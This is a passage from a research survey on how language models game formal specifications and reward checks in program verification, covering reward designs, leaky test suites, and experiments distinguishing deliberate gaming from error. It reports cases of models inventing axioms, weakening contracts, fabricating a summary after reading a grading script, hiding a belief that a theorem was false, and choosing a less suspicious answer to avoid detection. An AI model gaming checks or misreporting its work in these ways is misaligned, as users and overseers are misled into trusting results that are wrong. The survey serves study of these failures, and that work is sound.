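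The two checks are not enough without verification. The infeasible postcondition "false" passes the second check, but it earns no reward for verification.

With the subset reward, slightly fewer contracts verified, but their quality improved substantially instead of falling. On 300 harder programs made by chaining several functions together, the best model matched or exceeded the reference contract in 7.7% of cases, up from 4.7% before reinforcement learning. These rates are low, but the programs were hard for every model at the time. Claude, which had generated the training data, wrote contracts that verified for 2.7% of them, compared with 14.0% for the trained model. In a separate analysis, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote some meaningful postconditions after reinforcement learning that it had not produced in 128 attempts per program beforehand.

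The reward depends on the quality of the reference contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and the automatic pipeline kept those that Dafny could verify, with people doing only occasional spot checks. Some of the references may therefore be too easy to satisfy. If the reference for the ladder exercise were "result >= 0", a model could earn the full subset reward by repeating it.

Even with a decent reference contract, the reward stops rising once the model's contract implies the reference, so a stronger contract earns no more. Huang and colleagues give the example of a method that should report whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract requires such an item to exist if the method returns "true", but it puts no condition on "false", so a method that always returns "false" would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward like Re:Form's added a clause for the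 case where the first item matches. The resulting contract is provably stronger than the reference and received the full reward, but it still allows "false" when the match comes later in the list.

Yan and colleagues also tried their trained model on six small programs with typical Python bugs. It wrote non-trivial contracts for all six. Dafny rejected the buggy code in three cases, as it should, and the code verified in the other three. Some of the contracts added preconditions, such as a non-empty input or a non-zero divisor, which can reveal a hidden assumption to the user or exclude inputs the user needs.

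### Rewarding contracts that reject wrong outputs

Huang and colleagues replaced the reference contract with tests. Their system, SpecRL, also has a model add a specification to finished Dafny code. Before training, they run each program on a few inputs and record the outputs. A language model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak contract might allow. For a program that returns the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs include the sum of the elements (14), an arbitrary large number (100) and an element that is not the largest (3). Each training program has about 12 such tests, and all 58,256 tests for training and evaluation cost about $250.

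A contract's reward has four parts:

- 0.05 if the answer contains a readable Dafny file
- 0.15 more if the file compiles
- 0.30 more if it verifies
- up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects

An answer can earn a later part of the reward only if it has earned all the earlier parts. Unlike the subset reward, the last part keeps rising as the contract gets stronger. In the example with the named item, the reference contract rejects 2 of 8 wrong outputs, and the contract with the clause about the first item rejects 5. SpecRL's contract rejects all 8 because it requires the result to be "true" if and only if a matching item exists.

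SpecRL gives a reward of 0 to any answer with a trivial or vacuous clause, such as "ensures true" or "requires false". Without this rule, "ensures true" would receive 0.50 for verifying, even though it rejects no wrong outputs, while a good contract with a failed proof would receive 0.20. SpecRL also gives 0 to answers that contain an "assume" statement or change the program.

We can see the effect of the zero reward by testing each contract in the eight answers from the start of this section on four wrong outputs for [5, 3, 7]: 3, 5, 8 and 15.

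| Answers | Contract | Reward without the zero rule | Advantage | Reward with the zero rule | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | good, but the proof fails | 0.20 | −0.86 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| 2 | "ensures true" | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 1 | at least every element | 0.75 | +1.08 | 0.75 | +1.28 |
| 1 | good, with a working proof | 1.00 | +1.96 | 1.00 | +2.02 |

The tests alone separate the weak contract from the good one, since "at least every element" rejects 3 and 5 but allows 8 and 15. However, "ensures true" still has a positive advantage, so the model would keep learning to write it. With the zero rule, "ensures true" ranks below a good contract whose proof failed.

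The rule works only on trivial contracts it recognises. For example, "ensures m == m" is as weak as "ensures true", but if the rule missed it, the contract would score 0.50, again higher than an honest attempt that fails.

Huang and colleagues compared SpecRL with the supervised models it started from, which had learned by imitating examples, and with their own version of Re:Form's reward. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 232 long programs that were not in its training data, with eight attempts per program.

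| | Before reinforcement learning | Re:Form-style reward | SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs verified | 11.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 21.4% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| At least as strong as the reference | 6.5% | 7.8% | 9.1% |

SpecRL's contracts were stronger, and more of them verified. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain in verification to method calls, since most of these programs contain several methods and a weak contract on one can make a caller's proof fail.

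In the ablations, the researchers trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, with one part of the reward removed. Removing the test reward lowered the average share of wrong outputs that a single answer rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%, and fewer programs verified. Removing the reward for verifying raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning, because the model had learned to write demanding contracts that its proofs could not support. A reward for strength alone therefore also fails, though a user would notice because the verifier rejects the result.

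Neither ablation removed the zero reward for trivial contracts, so its effect is unknown. Without the test reward, SpecRL's contracts still rejected slightly more wrong outputs than the supervised model's (19.1% against 17.8%), whereas specification quality kept falling in Re:Form when verification was the only goal. The zero reward may explain this difference, but the two studies also used different models, training data and measures of quality.

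SpecRL, like Spec-Harness, runs the code and treats its outputs as correct, so a contract that copies a bug can earn the full reward. Huang and colleagues say that their measure describes the implementation and cannot recover an intention missing from the code. A model trained this way could become very good at writing strong contracts for buggy programs.

### When the tests that set the reward are too easy

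Most reinforcement learning for code uses tests instead of a verifier, and a test suite can also accept wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

Two groups of training runs used the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In one group, the reward required passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In the other, it required passing a different suite of about 105 tests per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then scored all the trained models on held-out tasks with the larger kind of suite.

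Training on the easy tests barely reduced the models' measured ability. Models trained on the larger suite scored 0.20 percentage points higher, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would not count as meaningfully worse.

The small test suites, however, inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, with no matching gain on held-out tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward but failed the larger suite, and found genuine bugs in 47.6% of them. The rest included programs that failed because of quirks in the test suites. In two other model families, the shares with genuine bugs were 45.4% and 62.8%.

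This looks much milder than what Tan found, probably because the loophole was of a different kind. An MBPP test gives an exact expected answer, so a program that always returns 0 would seldom pass three of them. The wrong programs that did pass looked like real attempts with a mistake. The packing contract, however, accepted 0 for every input, so the model could learn a trivial solution and repeat it.

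Zhang's evidence suggests that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones. Wrong programs were rewarded as often in the first steps as later, and doubling the length of training did not increase the rate. The model produced the same wrong outputs before training. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and Zhang limits the conclusions to models of this size.

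The result may not hold for larger models or longer training. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its mistakes do not average out as random scoring errors do. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which deliberately adding such persistent errors had effects ranging from a lower performance plateau to complete collapse. A more capable model may also find loopholes that a small one misses.

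The study offers a low-compute way to find easy tests before training starts. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Developers could check Dafny tasks similarly by collecting the untrained model's verified programs and running them on tests derived from the requirement. That would have shown that the packing contract was too easy to satisfy as soon as one program returned 0, without relying on another model's opinion of how faithful the contract was.

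## Telling deliberate gaming from error

An easy contract doesn't show why the model wrote it. The list-maximum contract that doesn't require the result to be in the list is equally weak whatever the reason, but the reason affects what to do next. A clearer request may fix a misunderstanding, but a model that knowingly drops a condition it can't prove may do it again and may not mention it.

### Three explanations for the same contract

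The omission may be a plain error, because the model misread the request or couldn't express the condition in Dafny. It may be a trained habit, where training has made short contracts likely without the model planning any of them. The small model in the Re:Form experiments that left out clauses it could not prove fits this description, and so do the short, repeated programs that Tan saw. Or it may be a deliberate shortcut, where the model recognised that the result had to be in the list and chose a contract that was easier to prove.

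| | Error | Trained habit | Deliberate shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | does not mention the condition, or tries to state it and fails | goes straight to a familiar short contract | mentions the condition, then drops it |
| When the proof gets harder | the contract stays the same | the contract is short even when the full one is easy to prove, unless failed proofs trigger the habit | the contract is full when the proof is easy and short when it is hard |
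| When asked what is missing | the model says nothing is, at least until it sees a counterexample | the model may or may not know | the model can name the condition, but may hide it |
| Direction of mistakes | some help the proof and some hinder it | they help the proof | they help the proof |

The explanations can also overlap. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, during reinforcement learning, came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions. Such training could produce a model that takes shortcuts both deliberately and out of habit.

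The direction of mistakes looks like the easiest of these to measure. A model that is simply bad at writing contracts should sometimes make them too strong or impossible to prove, but its mistakes will probably make the proof easier more than half the time. This is because the most common mistake is to forget something, and forgetting a postcondition always makes a contract easier to satisfy. Experts do this too, as the IronFleet case showed. It is fairer to compare the model's contracts with those it writes when it doesn't have to prove anything. If the model omits conditions more often when it has to produce a proof, forgetfulness doesn't explain the difference.

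Files that verify are also a biased sample of a model's mistakes. A contract that is too strong fails to verify, so the user never sees it, and the only mistakes left are those that still let the proof succeed. Anyone counting mistakes therefore needs to include the failed attempts. Even then, the count can't show whether a model writes easy contracts out of habit or by choice. A contract copied from faulty code can also make the proof succeed without any intent to game it.

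Some cases look like error in every respect. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK, a language with a built-in prover. In an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, one routine always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The prover accepted the code, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the fault. A misreading of the standard is enough to explain it.

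### An experiment with logic problems

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models distort a translation to get a proof accepted. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The model translates each problem's English premises into Lean axioms and its conclusion into a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. It answers True if it proves the theorem, False if it proves the negation, and Uncertain if it can prove neither.

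An example in the prompt has a blue cat and a rule that nice things are red. Whether the cat is red is uncertain, because no premise makes it nice. A model could force a proof by inventing that premise (the declarations of the names are left out here):

```
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Nice x → Red x
axiom T2 : Nice Cat    -- not among the premises
theorem cat_red : Red Cat := R1 Cat T2
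```

Lean accepts this. Listing the axioms that the proof uses isn't enough, because every genuine premise is also an axiom. Someone has to compare each axiom with the English text.

Kim and colleagues define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation that lets a proof succeed where a faithful one would not have. The definition says nothing about intent. They tried three conditions in which the model translated and proved in a single pass:

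- In the baseline, the model chose its answer freely. One of its three worked examples showed the answer Uncertain.
- In the directed condition, the prompt told the model to prove True in one attempt and False in another, or else to report Failure.
- The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and removed the example of reporting Failure.

A fourth condition split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. It then received that file, along with the original English, and had to supply the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. In every condition, the model could use Lean's error messages to revise, for up to three attempts. The researchers ran everything three times.

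The table combines both collections. Its percentages are out of the attempts where a wrong proof was possible, so for the directed and nudged conditions they exclude attempts to prove the right answer.

| | Baseline | Directed | Nudged | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 proved a wrong answer | 25 (2.8%) | 49 (4.4%) | 73 (6.5%) | 127 (14.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 proved a wrong answer | 27 (3.0%) | 55 (4.9%) | 61 (5.5%) | 111 (12.2%) |

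In a single pass, both models usually gave up rather than force a proof. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of their files, but many of those files contained no proof and came with the answer Uncertain or Failure. When the prompt specified an answer, the models reported Failure in 40% to 76% of cases.

Most of the wrong answers didn't come from gaming either. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 124 of them and judged that 95 (77%) rested on a faithful translation. The translation was unfaithful in 12 of the 75 wrong answers from the baseline and directed conditions (16%) and in 17 of the 49 from the nudged condition (35%), so the pressure may have had some effect. But of the 29 unfaithful translations, 11 added common knowledge that the premises lacked, and only 2 assumed the conclusion. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in these conditions.

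That finding depends on what they could detect. They looked mainly at wrong answers, problems where the model had "proved" both True and False, and changes between the two stages. They checked only a sample of the correct answers, which can also rest on an unfaithful translation. When they checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found 6 faults the judge had missed and some false alarms.

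### What changed with two stages

Splitting the work into two stages made things worse. While proving, GPT-5 added axioms to the locked file in 107 of its 909 attempts. Two of these were excluded because the problems were faulty. In the remaining 105, it assumed the conclusion in 59, added common knowledge in 17, added something invented in 13, and made the axioms contradict each other in 12, which allows anything to be proved. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the file. It mistranslated premises in the first stage, and comparing the two stages can't reveal those mistakes.

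GPT-5's behaviour is hard to explain as a translation error, because it invented the axioms after the first stage was over. It did this on 88 problems, but on 73 of them only in some runs. The behaviour also depended on difficulty, as runs with an invented axiom took 2.06 proof attempts on average and the others took 1.31. A deliberate shortcut would produce this pattern when a proof gets harder, but so would a habit triggered by failed proofs.

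Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their design may itself have induced unfaithful axioms. The instructions for the proving stage called for a complete file with a valid proof, and their only example was a success. The theorem was written in the first stage, before it was known to be true, so sometimes no proof existed. The model could still answer Uncertain, but the instructions didn't show how to do so with an unfinished proof.

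In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics, which the premises don't supply. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered Uncertain because it did not treat the added axiom as legitimate. That answer correctly indicated that the premises didn't settle the conclusion, but a pipeline that checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have recorded a success.

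DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it were already about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The model wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. This comes close to a deliberate shortcut, but most people would read the sentence the same way, and the model's answer, True, is correct.

The experiment used logic problems in Lean, so its rates don't carry over to program contracts. The problems came with no code to copy from, and the question already fixed most of what the theorem had to express. Inventing a premise is more like adding a precondition or an "assume" than leaving out a postcondition. Users who ask for verified code also rarely offer "uncertain" as an acceptable result. In both settings, though, the verifier cannot detect an unfaithful translation, and locking a file only helps if something compares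 it with the original afterwards. Asking for opposite answers should also work for contracts. If a model produces one verified "maximum" with the correct loop and another with a body that returns the first element, at least one of the contracts is wrong.

### Recorded reasoning

It is hard to find clear public cases where a coding model wrote down a decision to weaken its own contract. The closest case for tests is a Codex agent that knowingly wrote a test expecting the wrong area for a circle, although its instructions also pressured it to make every test pass.

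The best-known case involving theorems comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Taucher (2025) quotes the passage in *System card*, a thread on the Lean community's chat site. Asked to prove a difficult theorem, Opus 4 concluded in its private reasoning that the theorem was false. Another participant quotes more of that reasoning, in which the model observes that if so, "Lean won't be able to prove it". Its final response offered a plausible-looking proof without mentioning that conclusion. Opus 4 didn't change the theorem's statement, so it didn't game a specification, and Lean would have rejected the proof. But the case shows that a model can recognise a problem without reporting it, which is the part of a deliberate shortcut that worries people most.

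*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) prints the transcript of a data-entry task in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. The model read the grading script, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, shows the reasoning of a model that was gaming its reward while repairing a code repository. *Reward Hacking*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a case in which the model had a near-perfect answer that it had obviously cheated to get. It submitted a less suspicious answer instead, and its reasoning discussed how to avoid detection.

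In verified code, the written traces are more ambiguous. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, includes the log of an agent that was handling dates. An axiom in its file distinguishes valid dates from two kinds of invalid date, which raise different errors. The agent's postconditions allow only two results, and it wrote in a comment that both errors take the same branch. So the agent had noticed the distinction and dropped it, but it did so before any proof had failed. When the verifier then rejected the file for a syntax error, the agent fixed the syntax without weakening anything further. It may have thought that both errors should be handled the same way.

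In a stranger example from *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent wrote a predicate for who may join a clinical trial, and a second agent, running on GPT-4.1, had to write the check from its own reading of the rules. The second agent wrote in a comment that it found no limits on age or body-mass index and would therefore impose none. Its next line of code calls the first agent's predicate, which contradicts the comment and guarantees that the proof succeeds. The paper counts this as gaming because of the code's structure, and it was the only such case across four configurations. However, the second agent had to match a predicate whose definition it couldn't see, so calling that predicate was the only sure way to satisfy the postcondition.

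A model that gets stuck can report the problem instead of gaming the specification. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents that proved properties of C code for decompressing files. They had a rule to report gaps in the specification and leave the editing to its owner, which gave them an honest way to stop. One agent reached a goal that didn't follow from the stated invariant. It explained why, argued that the missing fact was true of the C code, and proposed a fix, which the owner accepted. The paper reports that no proof agent ever edited the specification, but there was no comparison without the rule, so this doesn't show how much difference the rule made.

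### Why written reasoning is incomplete evidence

A model may take the missing condition into account without mentioning it in its reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later models gamed their tasks 32% to 170% more often and wrote more about opportunities to do so. The researchers could not tell whether the later models thought about these opportunities more or only wrote down what the earlier models had left unsaid.

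A sentence can also appear in the reasoning without guiding the output. In another of Kim and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-R1 treated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The model acknowledged this reading in its reasoning and concluded there that the answer was Uncertain, but it answered True, when the correct answer was False.

The text treated as reasoning also varies. Outsiders usually see only summaries of what OpenAI's models write. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) required each model to fill in a "thoughts" field next to every command, but a model writes that field for whoever reads the log and can leave anything out. Changes in how models work could make deliberate gaming even harder to tell from error. According to the blog post *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, The Information has reported that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which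 can make written reasoning less faithful, though the same report found no such problem in practice with OpenAI's model Astra.

Asking the model afterwards has similar limits. A model that can name the missing condition when asked may not have considered it when writing the contract, and a model that confesses may only be agreeing with a suspicious user.

Experiments on behaviour avoid some of these difficulties. Gerson and Aditya had models play noughts and crosses on a large board and chess against a strong program. Models gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a defeat. They could spend points on a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. As hints required more points, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro used fewer of them and cheated more. When a hint required 11 points, a win with a hint was worth no more than a defeat without one, and these models almost never used hints. Smaller models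 often still did. Models were also more likely to cheat after trying and failing than after merely reading in a prompt that the task was hard. Behaviour driven by a fixed habit wouldn't change so smoothly as hints required more points, although Gerson and Aditya do not claim to have shown what the models were thinking.

The same design would work for contracts. One could give a model a single requirement that several correct programs satisfy, some much harder to verify than others, and vary the penalty for reporting an unfinished proof. If the model dropped conditions from its contracts only when the proof was hard and the penalty was high, that would be good evidence that it did so deliberately.

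If gaming were purely a reflex, giving models more time to think should reduce it, but the results are mixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models gamed at least as much as at any other setting.

### What to call it

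Kim and colleagues define gaming by its outcome. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do too, counting any high-scoring action that developers or users didn't intend. There are good reasons to define it this way. Anyone can check an outcome without having to infer intentions, which nobody can observe. A user who relies on a weak contract also suffers the same harm whether or not the weakness was deliberate. Finally, a definition that required intent would exclude small models trained against a verifier, which exploit contracts very effectively but may have no intent.

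Engineers who build verification tools often describe the same evidence in stronger words. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes weakening a postcondition as passing the verifier "dishonestly", and its method detects this by comparing two texts. In *DafnyPro* (2026), a model that was supposed to add only loop invariants to a program also changed "b := a+1" to "b := a", which the paper labels as cheating. The edit removes a case in which b starts beyond the end of the range, so simpler invariants are enough. Someone might also make this change after mistaking the original for an off-by-one error.

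The argument for reserving "gaming" for shortcuts the model recognised as such is that most readers take the word as an accusation. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports agents that proved weaker theorems than intended, sometimes by assuming what they should have derived. It says only that the statements had "drifted", which describes the fault without guessing at its cause. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) puts "cheat" in quotation marks and notes that a proof may fail its audit and still be valid. Defining gaming by its outcome can also make an argument circular. If gaming means mistakes that help the proof, then finding that all the gaming helped the proof is no evidence of intent.

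Recognition alone doesn't establish gaming, however. *Vero* (2026) let agents choose the algorithm they would verify, and the strongest ones replaced hard algorithms with others that were easier to reason about. In five cases, this let them prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code. The agents probably made these substitutions on purpose, but the task allowed them and the specifications stayed the same. This is good engineering unless the user needed something the specifications omitted, such as speed.

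It seems best to use "gaming" for the outcome, as the research papers do, and to add "deliberate" only when there is evidence that the model recognised the requirement. A reviewer of a single contract can usually leave out the model's motives and report something others can check, such as "The contract doesn't require the result to be in the list, and the proof fails when I add that."

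## How common easy specifications are

Published rates of easy specifications range from zero to about 95%. The researchers tested different models on different tasks, and they also counted different faults and divided by different totals. Anyone applying one of these rates to a new result needs to know how it was calculated.

### One hundred outputs, three rates

Suppose a model is asked for 100 Dafny methods, each with a contract, and 20 of the files it writes have syntax errors, while 12 of the other 80 have a contract that accepts a wrong answer.

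| | Files | With an easy contract | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Files that compile | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Files that verify | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The last rate, 25%, is the highest because easy contracts are easier to prove. Of the 12 easy contracts, 10 verify, compared with 30 of the other 68. The 25% is the relevant rate for someone who has just received a verified file, but most studies report a figure like one of the other two.

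These rates can change even when the contracts don't. If the model gets better at proofs and 70 files verify, including all 12 with easy contracts, the share of verified files with easy contracts falls from 25% to 17%, even though the number of such files rises from 10 to 12.

The reported rate depends as much on how a study defines a fault as on its denominator. Some studies count a contract as faulty if it allows two different outputs for the same input, even if the user would accept both. Others count any disagreement with a reference contract, which includes contracts that let no wrong program through and whose only fault is that they reject correct outputs.

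How common easy specifications are also depends on who wrote them and what information the writer had. A model given only an English description can misunderstand it, while one that is also given a correct program can copy the answer from there.

### Contracts that models wrote for contest problems

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The models had to write a precondition and a postcondition from each problem's description, but no program or proof. Each model worked as an agent that could run Verus and revise its files.

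The researchers then checked each contract on valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. Many of these tests came from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. When a hack succeeds, the site records what the broken program returned, so the wrong outputs come from people's actual mistakes. The median problem has 29 wrong outputs. A contract passed only if it classified every test correctly. The agents saw three sample tests, none of which contained an invalid input or a wrong output.

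One problem gives a range of whole numbers from l to r, always with an even number of members. The program must split the range into pairs so that the greatest common divisor of each pair is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote this condition for a pair:

```
(p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0)
```

The contract requires only that the two numbers are not both even. For the range from 3 to 6, a contestant's program returned the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6). Codeforces rejected that answer because 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3, but the contract accepted it.

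A program could make this mistake on many inputs and still pass verification. Suppose it pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair adds up to l + r, which is odd, so exactly one number in each pair is even and the contract holds for every range. A correct program can pair neighbours, such as 3 with 4 and 5 with 6.

In another problem, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles by this value, but the postcondition never called it, so the contract accepts any rectangle the sticks can form. An unused definition in a specification is worth investigating because it may belong to a condition the model left out.

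The following table gives the results for all six models. The last two columns are average shares of test cases, and syntax errors lower both.

| | Contracts that pass every test | Contracts that pass on all valid inputs and right outputs | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
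| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% | 29.7% | 28.8% |

The gap between the first two columns is the percentage of contracts that accept everything they should but also something they shouldn't. It is 18.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and between 3.3% and 7.6% for the other models.

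The gap is only a rough guide to how many contracts are easy to satisfy. It includes some whose only fault is that they accept invalid inputs, which makes them harder to satisfy. In one problem, for example, all but one of the given rectangles are guaranteed to share a point, and the program must find such a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini both left this guarantee out of the precondition, so a program would also have to handle rectangles with no such point. But the gap leaves out contracts that both accept a wrong output and reject a right one.

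The last two columns cover only postconditions. The two figures are within three points of each other for five of the six models, so these models had no strong tendency to write postconditions that were too permissive. GPT-5.3-Codex did have this tendency, with figures 11.2 points apart. The figures do not show how many postconditions accept at least one wrong output, because they are averages over test cases.

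The same contracts can score higher or lower depending on how researchers evaluate them. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 581 contracts, 527 compiled and 336 passed every test (57.8% of all contracts, or 63.8% of those that compiled). Agarwal and colleagues also used GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own 527 compiled contracts, and it approved 359 (68.1%), including 49 of the 191 that had failed a test.

GPT-5.3-Codex's overall success rate was stable across three runs, at 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%, but its results on individual problems varied. It succeeded on 75.6% of the problems at least once, but on only 34.8% all three times.

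GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had failed to specify correctly. Among 187 problems that have a single right output for each input and for which the model had written a faulty contract, it solved 153 (81.8%) in Python.

### A study that found no easy contracts

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They asked six models to specify the 164 HumanEval tasks in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They gave the models each task's description and a correct Python program.

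If a specification compiled, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove that the specification accepted every correct output in the test suite, an average of 756 per task. Specifications that passed were then tested against ten wrong outputs.

| | Compiled, of 164 | Proved to accept all right outputs | Proved to accept a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 25 | 0 |
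| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

None of the 107 specifications that reached the last stage was shown to accept a wrong output. This is encouraging, because easy specifications should be especially likely to reach that stage. A specification that is always true, for example, accepts every correct output and needs only a trivial proof.

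However, the check on wrong outputs was weak. Gemini first judged whether the specification accepted a wrong output and tried to prove that it did only if the answer was yes, so a mistaken "no" ended the check. The check also used only ten wrong outputs per task, compared with a median of 2,610 in VeriContest. And because the models could see a correct program, a specification copied from the code would have passed.

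Yang and colleagues suggest that simple tasks leave little room for overly permissive specifications. They say this agrees with the findings of Le-Cong and colleagues, who created the FormalBench benchmark. FormalBench compares specifications only with programs, not with requirements, so its completeness score does not measure how common easy specifications are.

Most of the specifications failed before the last stage. The paper calls syntax the first bottleneck, and it was the main one for the three weaker models. The three stronger models had more specifications fail on the right outputs than on syntax. For example, 36 of Gemini's own specifications failed on syntax, and another 82 compiled but lacked a proof for at least one right output.

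Some of these proofs may be missing because the prover failed to find them. The researchers also wrote specifications for all 164 tasks by hand, and Gemini could prove for only 50 of them (30.5%) that they accept every correct output. It could prove the same for 28.0% of its own specifications. The scores therefore depend heavily on how good Gemini is at proofs.

Some specifications were too strict. One task asks for the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a condition that compared the positions of the longest strings, but the condition failed when the same string occurred twice. For the list ["a", "a"], it required 1 ≤ 0, so no output could satisfy it.

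### Contracts compared with a description or a reference

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had people read contracts instead of running them on tests. VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages, tracks which parts of memory a function may use. The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on 303 C functions. The models started from an English description, a formal contract, or a formal contract with extra details such as memory allocation, and had to add everything VeriFast needed for a proof.

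At least two of the researchers compared each final contract with the starting point.

| Starting point | Equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal contract with extra details | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |

Models weakened 114 of the 909 contracts that began in English (12.5%), but only 2 of the 1,818 that began as formal contracts, so they rarely weakened an existing formal contract to get a proof through. Since almost all the weakened contracts began in English, we can use the totals to estimate how often each model weakened an English contract. The rate is about 18% for GPT-4o, 14% for Claude and 5% for Gemini.

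These percentages cover all outputs, including those that failed to verify. Only about 224 of the 909 outputs that began in English verified. These totals show only that weaker contracts make up between 0% and 51% of the verified outputs, depending on how many of the 114 weaker contracts verified.

The judgments are also uncertain. The raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters disagreed more than 275 times about contracts based on English descriptions, mainly because the descriptions were ambiguous, and settled the disagreements by discussion.

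Even an "equivalent" contract can be easy to satisfy, because some of the specifications the study started from were weak. For example, the function append_tail should add a value to the end of a linked list, but its English description and formal contract require only that it take a list without cycles and return one. A body that returns the original list unchanged satisfies both. The study therefore shows how often models lose conditions in translation, but not how often the resulting contracts match what a user would want.

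*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten general-purpose models on 189 programming tasks in Lean and compared the contracts they wrote with references that people had checked. The evaluator tried to prove that each contract agreed with the reference, and used tests when it could not. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 52.3% of its contracts judged correct on a single attempt.

The other 47.7% includes contracts that are too strict as well as those that are too permissive, so it is not the rate of easy specifications. The fault may be in the precondition or the postcondition, and Ye and colleagues report that postconditions were generally harder for models.

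The soundness rates for preconditions in *VERINA* and *Verus-SpecGym* measure opposite faults, because the two papers use "sound" differently. One task in *VERINA* is to remove the element at index k from an array, and the correct precondition is that k is less than the array's size. If a model requires k to be less than the size minus 1, the program no longer has to handle the last element, which makes the contract easier to satisfy. *VERINA* calls this precondition unsound. *Verus-SpecGym* would call it incomplete, and uses "unsound" for a precondition that permits too many inputs.

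### The rates side by side

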